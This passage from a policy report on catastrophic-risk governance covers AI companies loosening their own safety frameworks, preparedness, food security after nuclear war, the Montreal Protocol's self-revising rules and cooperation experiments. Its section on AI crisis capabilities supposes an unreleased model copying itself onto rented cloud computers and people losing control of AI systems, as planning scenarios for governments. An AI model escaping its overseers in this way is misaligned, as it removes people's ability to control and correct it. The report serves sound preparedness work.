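The power is more dangerous when the people who hold it benefit from using it. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of adjusting its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It announced that change, which is reasonably arguable because one company's precautions achieve less when others take none. According to *Silent Revision*, however, OpenAI did not list another change, which meant that smaller or modified versions of a model below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. In another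 framework, a promise that safety cases "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". These examples were chosen to illustrate the study's categories, so they do not show how common such changes are.

SMPAG's waiver was easier to trust because the agencies published their decision and the date by which they would reconsider it, anyone could follow the probability in the meantime, and none of the agencies stood to profit from the delay. AI companies could copy the first two of these features fairly easily by publishing each waiver with its reasons and an expiry date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* goes further and proposes translating the companies' differing thresholds into common numerical minimums, each with a list of the evidence an auditor would need. For AI-accelerated research, that evidence would include much of what Anthropic withheld from the public in November,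 so an auditor would need access to it and the authority to state whether the threshold had been crossed.

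## Preparing for damage whatever its cause

A government can't set a trigger for a threat that nobody has thought of, but it can still prepare for the damage. Hazard-independent preparedness means preparing for a type of damage, such as the loss of electricity or food, whatever causes it. For example, a hospital's generator will run its ventilators whether a storm, a hacker or a solar flare has brought down the grid.

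*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what helps societies withstand global catastrophes. It sorts seven hazards into three types of damage, shown in the first three rows below. The fourth row covers the loss of trade, which could accompany any of the others.

| Damage | Possible causes | Preparation that helps in each case |
|---|---|---|
| Too little sunlight for crops | Nuclear war, a huge eruption, an asteroid or comet | Food stores, hardier crops, foods that need little sun |
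| Loss of electricity and other infrastructure | Cyberattack, solar storm, a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere | Backup power, manual controls, stored fuel |
| Widespread disease | A natural or engineered pathogen | Protective equipment, hospital capacity, border controls |
| Loss of trade | War, export bans, closed borders | Reserves of grain, medicine and fertiliser |

The cause still matters for repairs. After a storm, engineers can reconnect a line, but after a cyberattack the intruder may still be in the control system. One type of damage can also lead to another. Under a dimmed sun, solar and wind power would produce less, and frost could reach deep enough to damage most piped water supplies north of 25° latitude, according to *no place to hide*, Jehn's summary of the review.

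### Three layers of defence

Preparing for damage is the last of three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

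$$p = c \times g \times e$$

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If each is 20%, p is 0.8%. Halving any one of them cuts p to 0.4%, and halving all three cuts it to 0.1%.

Reducing the probability for any one layer lowers the risk of extinction by the same proportion. Suppose c is 50% and g is 20%. Taking ten percentage points off c lowers the risk by a fifth, while taking ten points off g halves it. Money should therefore go to the layer where the next halving is cheapest. For a large asteroid, that is unlikely to be response, because almost nothing can keep the damage local after impact, but astronomers can look for asteroids and governments can store food. For most other threats, each further halving of a layer's probability tends to cost more than the one before, so a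 large budget ends up spread over all three layers, while a small budget may do the most good in one.

The formula is always true, because g and e are the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed. Analysts can misapply it by measuring each layer in ordinary conditions and multiplying the results. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time in peacetime, but there is a 5% chance of a major war in which each fails 60% of the time. Averaged over war and peace, each layer fails 12.5% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.2%. The true figure is about 1.2%, six times as high, because the layers tend to fail together.

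| Policy | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.18% |
| Halve each layer's failure rate in peacetime only | 1.09% |
| Halve the chance of war | 0.64% |

The second policy removes only about 7% of the risk, although it would look like an eightfold improvement in any peacetime test. Making war less likely removes nearly half of the risk without improving any of the layers.

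Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions like this risk factors. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the airport was so congested that pilots could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and taking off. A catastrophe can itself be a risk factor, because a society recovering from one will be less able to withstand the next. *Defence in Depth* does not model such links between layers, which can increase or reduce risk. Travel restrictions in a pandemic, for example, could delay research on a treatment but also make it harder for terrorists to move around.

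### What the safeguards cost

Most safeguards look like waste in a normal year. The cost of a reserve depends heavily on whether people also use the product routinely. A hospital that uses 1,000 packs of an antibiotic a month can hold 6,000 in reserve and waste none, because staff hand out the oldest first and each pack waits only six months. If a drug is useful only in a disaster and expires after two years, a hospital holding the same reserve throws away 3,000 packs a year.

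Spare capacity can be good value. Suppose a town needs four water pumps in a crisis, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing. With exactly four, the chance of a shortage is 18.5%. A fifth pump adds a quarter to the cost and cuts that chance to 2.3%. But if all five pumps depend on one substation that also has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of a shortage rises to about 7%, and a sixth pump would only reduce it to about 5%.

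Separating networks stops failures from spreading between them but also prevents them from sharing resources. Two regions might each need 120 units of power at their busiest hour but, because those hours differ, never more than 200 in total. If they separate permanently, they need 240 units of capacity instead of 200. *Resilience to global catastrophe* (Baum, 2018) describes the same trade-off for trade, which lets one region rescue another but can also spread a failure through supply chains that hold little stock. Links that can disconnect in an emergency and reconnect later, like Spain's lines to France in the 2025 blackout, provide much of the benefit of both connection and separation.

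Manual fallbacks require staff who still know how to use them. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. A modern grid that needs fewer engineers in normal times may not have that option.

Some factories can switch to making substitutes. *no place to hide* lists paper mills, breweries and biorefineries that could be converted to produce food. The options are limited, since a semiconductor plant, for example, cannot make vaccines. Heavily industrialised countries also depend more on digital infrastructure. Smallholder farms, by contrast, would lose little if fuel and fertiliser disappeared, but they produce less food to begin with.

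### Feeding people without much sunlight

In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effect on farming and found that 5 million tonnes of soot would cut the calories produced by the world's main crops by 7%, and 47 million tonnes by up to 50%. In their scenario of a war between the United States and Russia, 150 million tonnes of soot would cut them by about 90% after three to four years.

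Whether people starve after a disaster depends partly on how they use the crops that remain. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated that people ate 55% of the calories the world's crops produced. Animals ate 36%, and about an eighth of that reached people as meat, milk and eggs. The other 9% went to fuel and industry. The table applies those shares to an invented country that has no trade and whose crops provide 4,000 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, compared with the 2,100 or so that people need.

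| Fall in crop output | Food if present uses continue | Food if all crops go to people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,370 kcal | 4,000 kcal |
| 7% | 2,210 kcal | 3,720 kcal |
| 50% | 1,190 kcal | 2,000 kcal |
| 90% | 240 kcal | 400 kcal |

After a 7% fall there is still enough food, but Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 250 million people would die in that scenario if trade stopped, because they live in countries that cannot feed themselves. After a 50% fall, the country can almost feed everyone if it stops feeding grain to animals, though waste and spoilage would leave less than the table shows. After a 90% fall, the harvest cannot feed everyone, however it is divided.

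Stored grain could fill the gap for a while. A kilogram contains about 3,500 kcal, so making up the missing 1,700 kcal a day takes roughly 180 kilograms per person per year. For 70 million people that is about 12 million tonnes, close to Britain's annual wheat harvest. A rich country could build such a store over a decade. The whole world would need about 1.4 billion tonnes, nearly half of its annual cereal harvest, to get through one year.

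The shortage could last much longer than that, so a store mainly buys time to produce other food. In 2024, Jehn and other researchers simulated seaweed farms in the tropical oceans after the worst of these wars. Within 9 to 14 months, the farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand. Seaweed contains so much iodine that it could safely make up only about 15% of people's diet, so much of the harvest would have to go to animals and fuel. In the invented country, the seaweed people could safely eat adds 315 kcal to the 400 from crops, which leaves two-thirds of the need unmet. The rest would have to come from stores, sugar made from wood, and crops moved to warmer places.

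The crop losses, the seaweed harvest and the amount of soot are all model results. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated urban fires in 2018 and found that far less soot would rise high enough to matter. The evidence for the volcanic scenario is better. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by roughly half a degree, and harvests failed across Europe and North America the following year. Volcanic haze clears within a few years, so less stored food would be needed.

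Some of the substitute foods are proven on a modest scale. Farmers already grow seaweed by the million tonnes, and German factories in the Second World War made sugar from wood and grew edible yeast on it. Nobody knows how quickly this could be done for a whole population. In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (2026), Jehn therefore asks governments to fund pilot projects now and to agree emergency trade rules in advance. He told Wild in *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* that countries would probably struggle to find a good compromise on food after a catastrophe.

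### What tests of preparedness find

Exercises show whether plans work together, which may not be clear from reading each one separately. For example, twenty hospitals might each have a generator, fuel for two days and a contract for more, and each might pass its own inspection. In a joint exercise, the organisers might discover that all twenty contracts are with the same company, which has only five tankers and fills them with electric pumps that could stop working in a power cut.

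Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated a severe influenza pandemic with about 950 participants. It found that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and produced 22 detailed recommendations. Officials had completed fewer than half by June 2020. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, so the exercise tested how to live with a pandemic rather than how to stop one. Exercise Alice, held earlier in 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and was much closer to what happened in 2020. Its participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. Britain ran a much larger pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

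In *Are we ready?*, published in November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded that the UK was underprepared and the government "appears complacent". Most plans deal with one emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, not several that occur together or cause one another. The committee was shocked to learn that Britain gets 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China, and that its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Only one manufacturer remains in Europe. Nine retailers account for about 94.5% of the food sold through British supermarkets.

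The committee wants the law to require companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests. A statement from the UK Parliament adds that these should cover several sectors at once, which would reveal the shared tankers. The committee also asks for reserves of essential supplies, and wants television to continue to be broadcast from masts because it would still reach people if the internet failed. Williams (2026), in a consultant's commentary also titled *Are we ready?*, notes that the food reserves should include fertiliser.

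These proposals are sensible, but the committee's economic argument is weak. It says preparation is markedly cheaper than recovery and cites the £14.7 billion a year that Britain spends recovering from cyberattacks. To support that comparison, the committee would need to estimate how much of that sum better preparation would save and what the preparation would cost.

The UK government has made a start with its Be Ready campaign, launched in October, which advises households to keep three days of supplies, including three litres of drinking water per person per day (36 litres for a family of four). These supplies would have been ample for the blackout in Spain, which lasted less than a day, but would make almost no difference in a year without a harvest. Still, families who can manage alone for three days give the emergency services time to help those who cannot. Mengesha and colleagues report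 that officials also assessed all 23 of the country's national response capabilities this year and, for the first time, had a "red team" look for weaknesses.

Real disasters test preparedness more harshly than exercises do. According to *no place to hide*, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during Covid-19, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though they generally scored worse on a well-known index of health security. The paper also reports that places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected in 2020 and 2021, while the rest had 166.5 more. These comparisons are strong evidence that the index overlooked something important, but weaker evidence for copying the strategy, since a country with long land borders would find it much harder to keep a virus out.

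Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents, 75 selected from an initial 3,200 and 77 recommended by experts. Effective government, social trust and low inequality appeared to help against every type of damage. The review listed any factor that was mentioned even once, so the list is more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of what works. The documents named Australia as resilient more often than any other country, but it too relies on trade, and the review found no complete refuge. Jehn and colleagues chose not to rank countries, partly because nobody can say on technical grounds whether low inequality matters more than a domestic fertiliser industry.

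### Capabilities for an AI crisis

The AI planning study by Mengesha and colleagues, published in August 2026, uses the same logic for a threat whose form is still unknown. It defines a capability as an action a government can take on a particular target, such as containing an AI model or the computers it runs on. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let it order a shutdown, even if they do not know why the model copied itself.

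Raters then judged whether each of 13 capabilities would help in a given scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They thought governments could improvise only one. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, they judged 12 of the 13 indispensable. Unlike the three layers, where one success is enough, a response to these scenarios needs all 12 to work. If each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is only 54%. Biological attacks and cyberattacks looked somewhat easier to handle, because governments can use institutions they already have.

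These ratings, like the study's rankings, are preliminary, but the study's two cheapest recommendations do not depend on them. Governments could decide now which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and check whether the officials, companies and foreign regulators who would have to work together already know and trust one another.

### Whether resilience crowds out prevention

A government that can survive a disaster may try less hard to avoid it. In a 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson criticise approaches that treat the symptoms of global risk but not the forces that cause it. In the formula for the three layers, if grain stores halve e but make leaders so confident that c doubles, the risk of extinction stays the same. The world would still be worse off, because there would be twice as many catastrophes and food stores cannot save people who die in the first hours.

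Boyd and Wilson nevertheless recommend general resilience to keep people's basic needs met. The strongest reason is that some disasters, such as a supereruption, cannot be prevented. Preparing also takes very little away from prevention in a country like New Zealand, which has little influence over whether distant powers fight a nuclear war but can decide how much food and fuel to keep. The objection that preparing weakens prevention is stronger for the nuclear powers, whose leaders can do most to avoid the war and might take more risks if they expected their own population to survive it. For them, storing grain makes sense only if the money does not come out of arms control.

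## Institutions that revise their own rules

An exercise helps only if somebody changes the plan afterwards, and British officials did not finish most of the changes recommended after Exercise Cygnus. An adaptive institution's own rules oblige it to revise them. It has a duty to monitor the problem, a date for reviewing the evidence, a body that can change the rules without renegotiating the whole agreement, and a way to undo a change that turns out badly. Its rules settle who will choose later measures and when, rather than setting out those measures in advance as an adaptive pathway does.

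A speed limit shows why each part matters. If nobody counts the crashes, the yearly review has nothing to discuss. If only parliament can change the limit, the review will probably end in a recommendation to a minister. A council will hesitate to lower the limit if it can never raise it again.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up to it and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Researchers still disagreed about its cause in September 1987, when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and research aircraft were collecting the decisive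 measurements over Antarctica.

The original Montreal Protocol would only have cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. In the late 1980s the world was releasing CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, roughly three times as fast as the atmosphere destroyed it, so halving emissions would still have left them at about one and a half times the rate of destruction. Because the atmosphere destroys a fixed share of the gas each year, the concentration would have kept rising until it was about 50% higher.

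Governments tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows the CFC consumption each version allowed richer countries, as a share of the 1986 level.

| Version | 1994 | 1996 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 80% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Developing countries had until 2010 to reach zero.

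The treaty made such changes fairly easy. Since 1990, Article 6 of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has required members to assess the controls at least every four years, using evidence from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. Members can then change the limits on any substance already on the treaty's lists. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires them to seek consensus, but as a last resort allows a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The result binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the 1992 cuts took effect this way in September 1993. Members have always reached consensus,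 but the possibility of losing a vote gives countries more reason to compromise.

The Montreal Protocol's original voting rule required a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled substances, so a few rich countries could together have blocked any change. The London meeting replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, according to the amendment published by the Ozone Secretariat. It also set up a fund to help developing countries pay to stop using the substances. China and India joined soon afterwards.

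The treaty also lets members loosen limits. They can exempt uses they agree are essential, which kept CFC inhalers available to people with asthma for years after 1996. They can also take a substance off the lists, but through a slower procedure.

Adding a substance also takes the slower procedure, an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. As the treaty phased out CFCs, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) became common replacements because they don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed on an amendment to phase them down. By September 2025, 164 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

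The Montreal Protocol controls only the chemicals it lists, so it can miss others that deplete ozone. In *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane*, Hossaini, Chipperfield and colleagues (2017) warned about an unlisted industrial chemical that was increasing rapidly. If its emissions stay near their 2019 level, the Antarctic ozone layer could take about five years longer to recover than without them, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only asking the expert panels for more information about nitrous oxide, another uncontrolled gas that depletes ozone, and withdrew the proposal as soon as it had presented it. Some delegates thought the gas lay outside the treaty's scope, according to IISD, an institute that follows environmental negotiations.

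### CFC-11 that nobody had reported

By 2010 the legal production of CFC-11 had all but ended, and its concentration in the air was falling. Scientists can estimate emissions from that fall by simple bookkeeping. If C is the concentration, E the emissions in a year and τ the gas's average lifetime, then

$$E = \Delta C + \frac{C}{\tau}$$

where ΔC is the change in concentration over the year. With about 235 parts per trillion in the air and a lifetime of about 52 years, the atmosphere destroyed some 4.5 parts per trillion a year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only 2.1 a year, so emissions, mostly leaks from old foam and equipment, must have added about 2.4. A few years later the fall had slowed to about 1.0 a year, which implies that emissions had risen to about 3.5.

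That calculation overstates the rise, because a change in air circulation caused part of the slowdown. Stephen Montzka and colleagues allowed for this in 2018 and concluded that emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production, so somebody was probably making the gas illegally.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level. A modelling study from that year, *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, found that the extra gas had so far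 done very little damage. If factories had put most of it into foam, from which it escapes slowly, the ozone hole might recover about two years later than it otherwise would.

This was a success for monitoring, but the extra emissions lasted seven years, and the success depended on having instruments downwind of the factories. Nobody has located the source of the remaining increase with the same confidence, because large parts of the world have no suitable station.

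Monitoring coverage may get worse. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how the stations would operate, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions are well above what countries report. According to an earlier Ozone Secretariat update, scientists had identified no new sources since 2015. Members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily, which is a weak response to a gap that has lasted more than a decade.

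### Judging whether the rules work

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates may change with the full report of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which is hosted by NOAA and due at the end of this year.

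The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached around the year 2000. The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of these chemicals, which governments can control directly. If it had tied its limits to the size of the hole, its members might have relaxed them one year and tightened them the next.

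Even this measure has a gap, because the treaty's definition of production leaves out feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. For every million tonnes of feedstock, each extra percentage point of leakage releases 10,000 tonnes, not far below the weight of the illegal CFC-11. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and space debris together could delay the recovery by up to a decade. The review procedure exposed the faulty assumption, but it cannot make governments act on it. In November 2025, members postponed a decision on feedstocks, as IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025)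 records.

### Why ozone was an easier case

In 1987 a fairly small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. They had begun to look for substitutes they could expect to sell, so a ban threatened their existing products more than their survival. Governments could count production at the factory. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive. Funding for developing countries helped too, and still does. Members have just agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, although almost half of it is left over from earlier years.

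Protecting the ozone layer was difficult in some ways. In 1987 companies lacked good substitutes for many uses of CFCs, and the prospect of tighter limits gave them a reason to develop some. But fossil fuels have far more producers and users than CFCs did, and pathogens and software can be made without a large factory that an inspector could visit.

The climate regime has regular reviews but no shared power to change the rules. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge and renews it every five years, and no majority can tighten it. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted pledges for the new cycle, according to a draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The draft puts expected warming at around 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full, down from more than 4°C in some projections made before the agreement.

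Governments can bargain even over when scientific evidence is supplied. In October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, should publish its next reports (Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, 2026). The Montreal Protocol avoids this dispute by setting the interval between scientific assessments in the treaty.

The treaty against biological weapons is weaker still. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) found that the treaty had no inspection system, a support unit of three people and very little capacity to follow new science. The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and its own scientific advisers.

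### How rarely domestic rules revise themselves

A national government should find it easier to revise its own rules, since it doesn't need to persuade other states. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that did so. They define planned adaptation as requiring both an advance commitment to re-examine a rule and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that review.

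Presidents from Carter to Clinton ordered agencies to review their existing rules, with little visible result. Researchers examined 32 initiatives and dropped over half because they could not confirm that the reviews had happened or had dealt with anything substantial. Other agencies either changed rules without gathering evidence or gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies on the effects of its regulations, but its staff knew of no regulation that had changed as a result.

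Five of the 32 programmes remained: air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition standards and animal nutrition standards. This share overstates how common the practice is, because the researchers had sought out promising cases.

The air pollution programme shows how regular reviews can improve a rule. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its standards every five years and funded research to inform the reviews. The agency began by limiting all airborne dust. Studies then showed that smaller particles do more harm, so it moved its limit to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added one for those under 2.5. By one set of estimates, controlling particles accounted for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. But the agency often missed its deadlines, and some reviews began only after lawsuits.

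Congress or another outsider pushed for the strongest programmes, while the agencies mostly resisted. All five programmes also separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. This separation matters because a regulator that investigates its own approvals has a reason not to find fault with them. The board that investigates American air crashes became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight and critics accused the regulator of resisting a fix.

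Drug regulation long relied on a weaker arrangement, in which busy doctors reported side effects if they suspected them. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes an alternative called adaptive licensing. Regulators would approve a drug earlier but only for the patients most likely to benefit, follow those patients through registries and health records, and then revise the licence. Patients would get promising drugs sooner, but regulators would know less about the drugs at approval, so safety would depend on the quality of the follow-up.

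A sunset clause goes further than a review, because the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. Systematic evidence on these clauses is thin, and recent experience is not very encouraging. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required members of Parliament to vote every six months on its temporary powers. At the first vote they had 90 minutes to debate, could only keep or reject the powers as a package, and kept them by 330 votes to 24. In 2001, the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020 during a political dispute.

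Expiry dates also favour a rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal. In January 2021 the US health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would have expired unless staff reviewed them on time. The next administration withdrew it before it took effect, partly because the reviews would have taken so much staff time and money. For a safeguard against catastrophe, a compulsory review that leaves the rule in force seems much safer than an expiry date. Sunset clauses are better suited to temporary emergency powers, where the danger is that the powers outlast the emergency.

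### What flexibility costs

Rules that may change discourage investment, including investment in safety. Suppose a company can buy cleaner equipment that costs 90 and earns 15 a year for ten years, but only while the present rule lasts. If the rule has a 20% chance of changing at the end of each year, the equipment earns about 67 on average, and the company will not buy it. The chance that the rule changes within five years is about 67%. If the rule has that same chance of changing at a single review after five years, and cannot change at any other time, the equipment earns about 100 on average, and the company buys it. Scheduling reviews in advance therefore lets officials revise rules while discouraging much less investment, provided that they keep to the schedule.

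Every review also gives opponents another chance to weaken the rule. Large companies can send lawyers and scientists to each review, while the people the rule protects may not know it is happening. McCray and colleagues suspect this is why campaign groups, too, rarely ask for regular reviews. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the change. The risk of weakening is greatest when the restricted party revises the rule itself, as when AI companies rewrite their own safety frameworks.

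These methods of revising rules can also be slow. The timetable of the ozone assessment, published by NOAA, began with a discussion paper in 2024 and required journals to have accepted every cited study by 1 June 2026. A proposal to change the limits must reach members at least six months before their meeting, and the change normally takes effect six months after the notice. Even if nobody objected, a study that met the June deadline could lead to a binding limit only in about 2028. A two-year delay is tolerable for gases that stay in the air for decades but far too long for a new virus. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report, extends these methods to self-driving cars and synthetic biology, where a product may change several times within one review cycle. Officials facing a fast threat need the power to act first, with a review soon afterwards.

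### Rules that are meant to be hard to change

Some rules work only if people believe that nobody will revise them. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain where a government doesn't want people to live. The government announces that it will not build flood defences there. If people expect it to build them anyway once there are enough houses, they will move in, and the government will then have good reason to protect them. Each decision is sensible at the time, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

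An institution that promises to stop a dangerous project when warning signs appear will face the most pressure to revise that promise just when it is supposed to take effect, because by then the project has staff, investors and rivals. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in some circumstances, which shows how little such a promise binds a company that can rewrite it.

A fixed rule can cover new technology if it is broad enough. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban any hostile use of chemistry or biology, as Rhodes and Kemp explain, so governments do not have to amend them whenever somebody invents a new agent. A list of forbidden agents would be more precise but would be out of date almost at once. However, broad rules lead to disputes over borderline cases, such as which chemicals police may use.

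An institution can avoid most of this conflict by keeping some things fixed and leaving others open to change. The Montreal Protocol has kept the same aim, the eventual elimination of ozone-depleting substances, while its dates, quantities and exemptions have changed many times. Where a mistake would be permanent, it also makes sense to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by requiring a larger majority and published evidence for loosening. This makes restrictions harder to reverse, so it suits activities that people can do without. A ban on creating mirror bacteria is a good candidate. Officials could quickly extend it to a newly dangerous laboratory step, but would need an independent finding of safety before relaxing it.

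## Cooperation between states under uncertainty

A national ban on mirror bacteria protects nobody if a laboratory in another country is free to make them. Protection from such a threat is a public good, meaning it reaches everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the temptation to leave the work to others depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett applied this idea to global threats in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

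### How countries' efforts add up

Suppose ten countries share a threat. Acting costs a country 3, and full protection is worth 10 to each. The table gives one country's net gain from acting and from staying out.

| Protection depends on | Example | If all the others act | If none of the others acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | Act 7, stay out 9 | Act −2, stay out 0 |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Act 7, stay out 0 | Act −3, stay out 0 |
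| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Act 7, stay out 10 | Act 7, stay out 0 |

In an example with ten countries, each country that cuts emissions adds 1 to the protection of all ten. Whatever the others do, a country's net payoff is 2 higher if it stays out, but if all ten stay out, each gets 0 instead of the 7 it would get if all ten acted. A treaty has to change those payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries outside it.

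Eradication fails if the disease survives anywhere. A country gains nothing by staying out once the others have acted, so the difficulty is trusting the others to succeed. With these numbers, acting is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others succeed is above 30%. If their chances are independent, each must be more than 87% likely to succeed when there are nine others, and more than 99% likely when there are 189. Richer countries can improve those odds by paying for work in poorer ones, as they did for smallpox, which last spread naturally in 1977. Polio has persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan long after most of the world got rid of it.

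One capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody. Each capable country would prefer that another paid for the mission, but would rather pay than be hit, so free riding does little harm. The greater worry is that a country might act against the wishes of the rest. A deflection that fell short could move the impact from one country to another, and a single government could start spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet without other countries' consent.

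Disease outbreaks combine all three patterns. Early detection depends on the country with the weakest surveillance, a vaccine may need only one successful laboratory, and slowing the spread depends on what everyone does.

### Experiments with a shared threshold

Cooperation should be easier when everyone knows that a disaster will follow if their joint effort falls below a certain threshold. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

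| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The students facing a 10% risk were right to keep their money, and those facing a 50% risk had nothing to gain on average by paying. Only the groups facing a 90% risk clearly had a reason to cooperate, and half of them failed. Most of the unsuccessful groups narrowly missed the target, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* calls the worst possible outcome. A group that collects €118 has paid nearly the full amount, and at a 90% risk its members keep only about €2 each on average, less than if they had paid nothing.

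Later experiments varied players' wealth and their ability to communicate. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players unequal sums, from €20 to €60, and found that they shared the burden unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions from the poor. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

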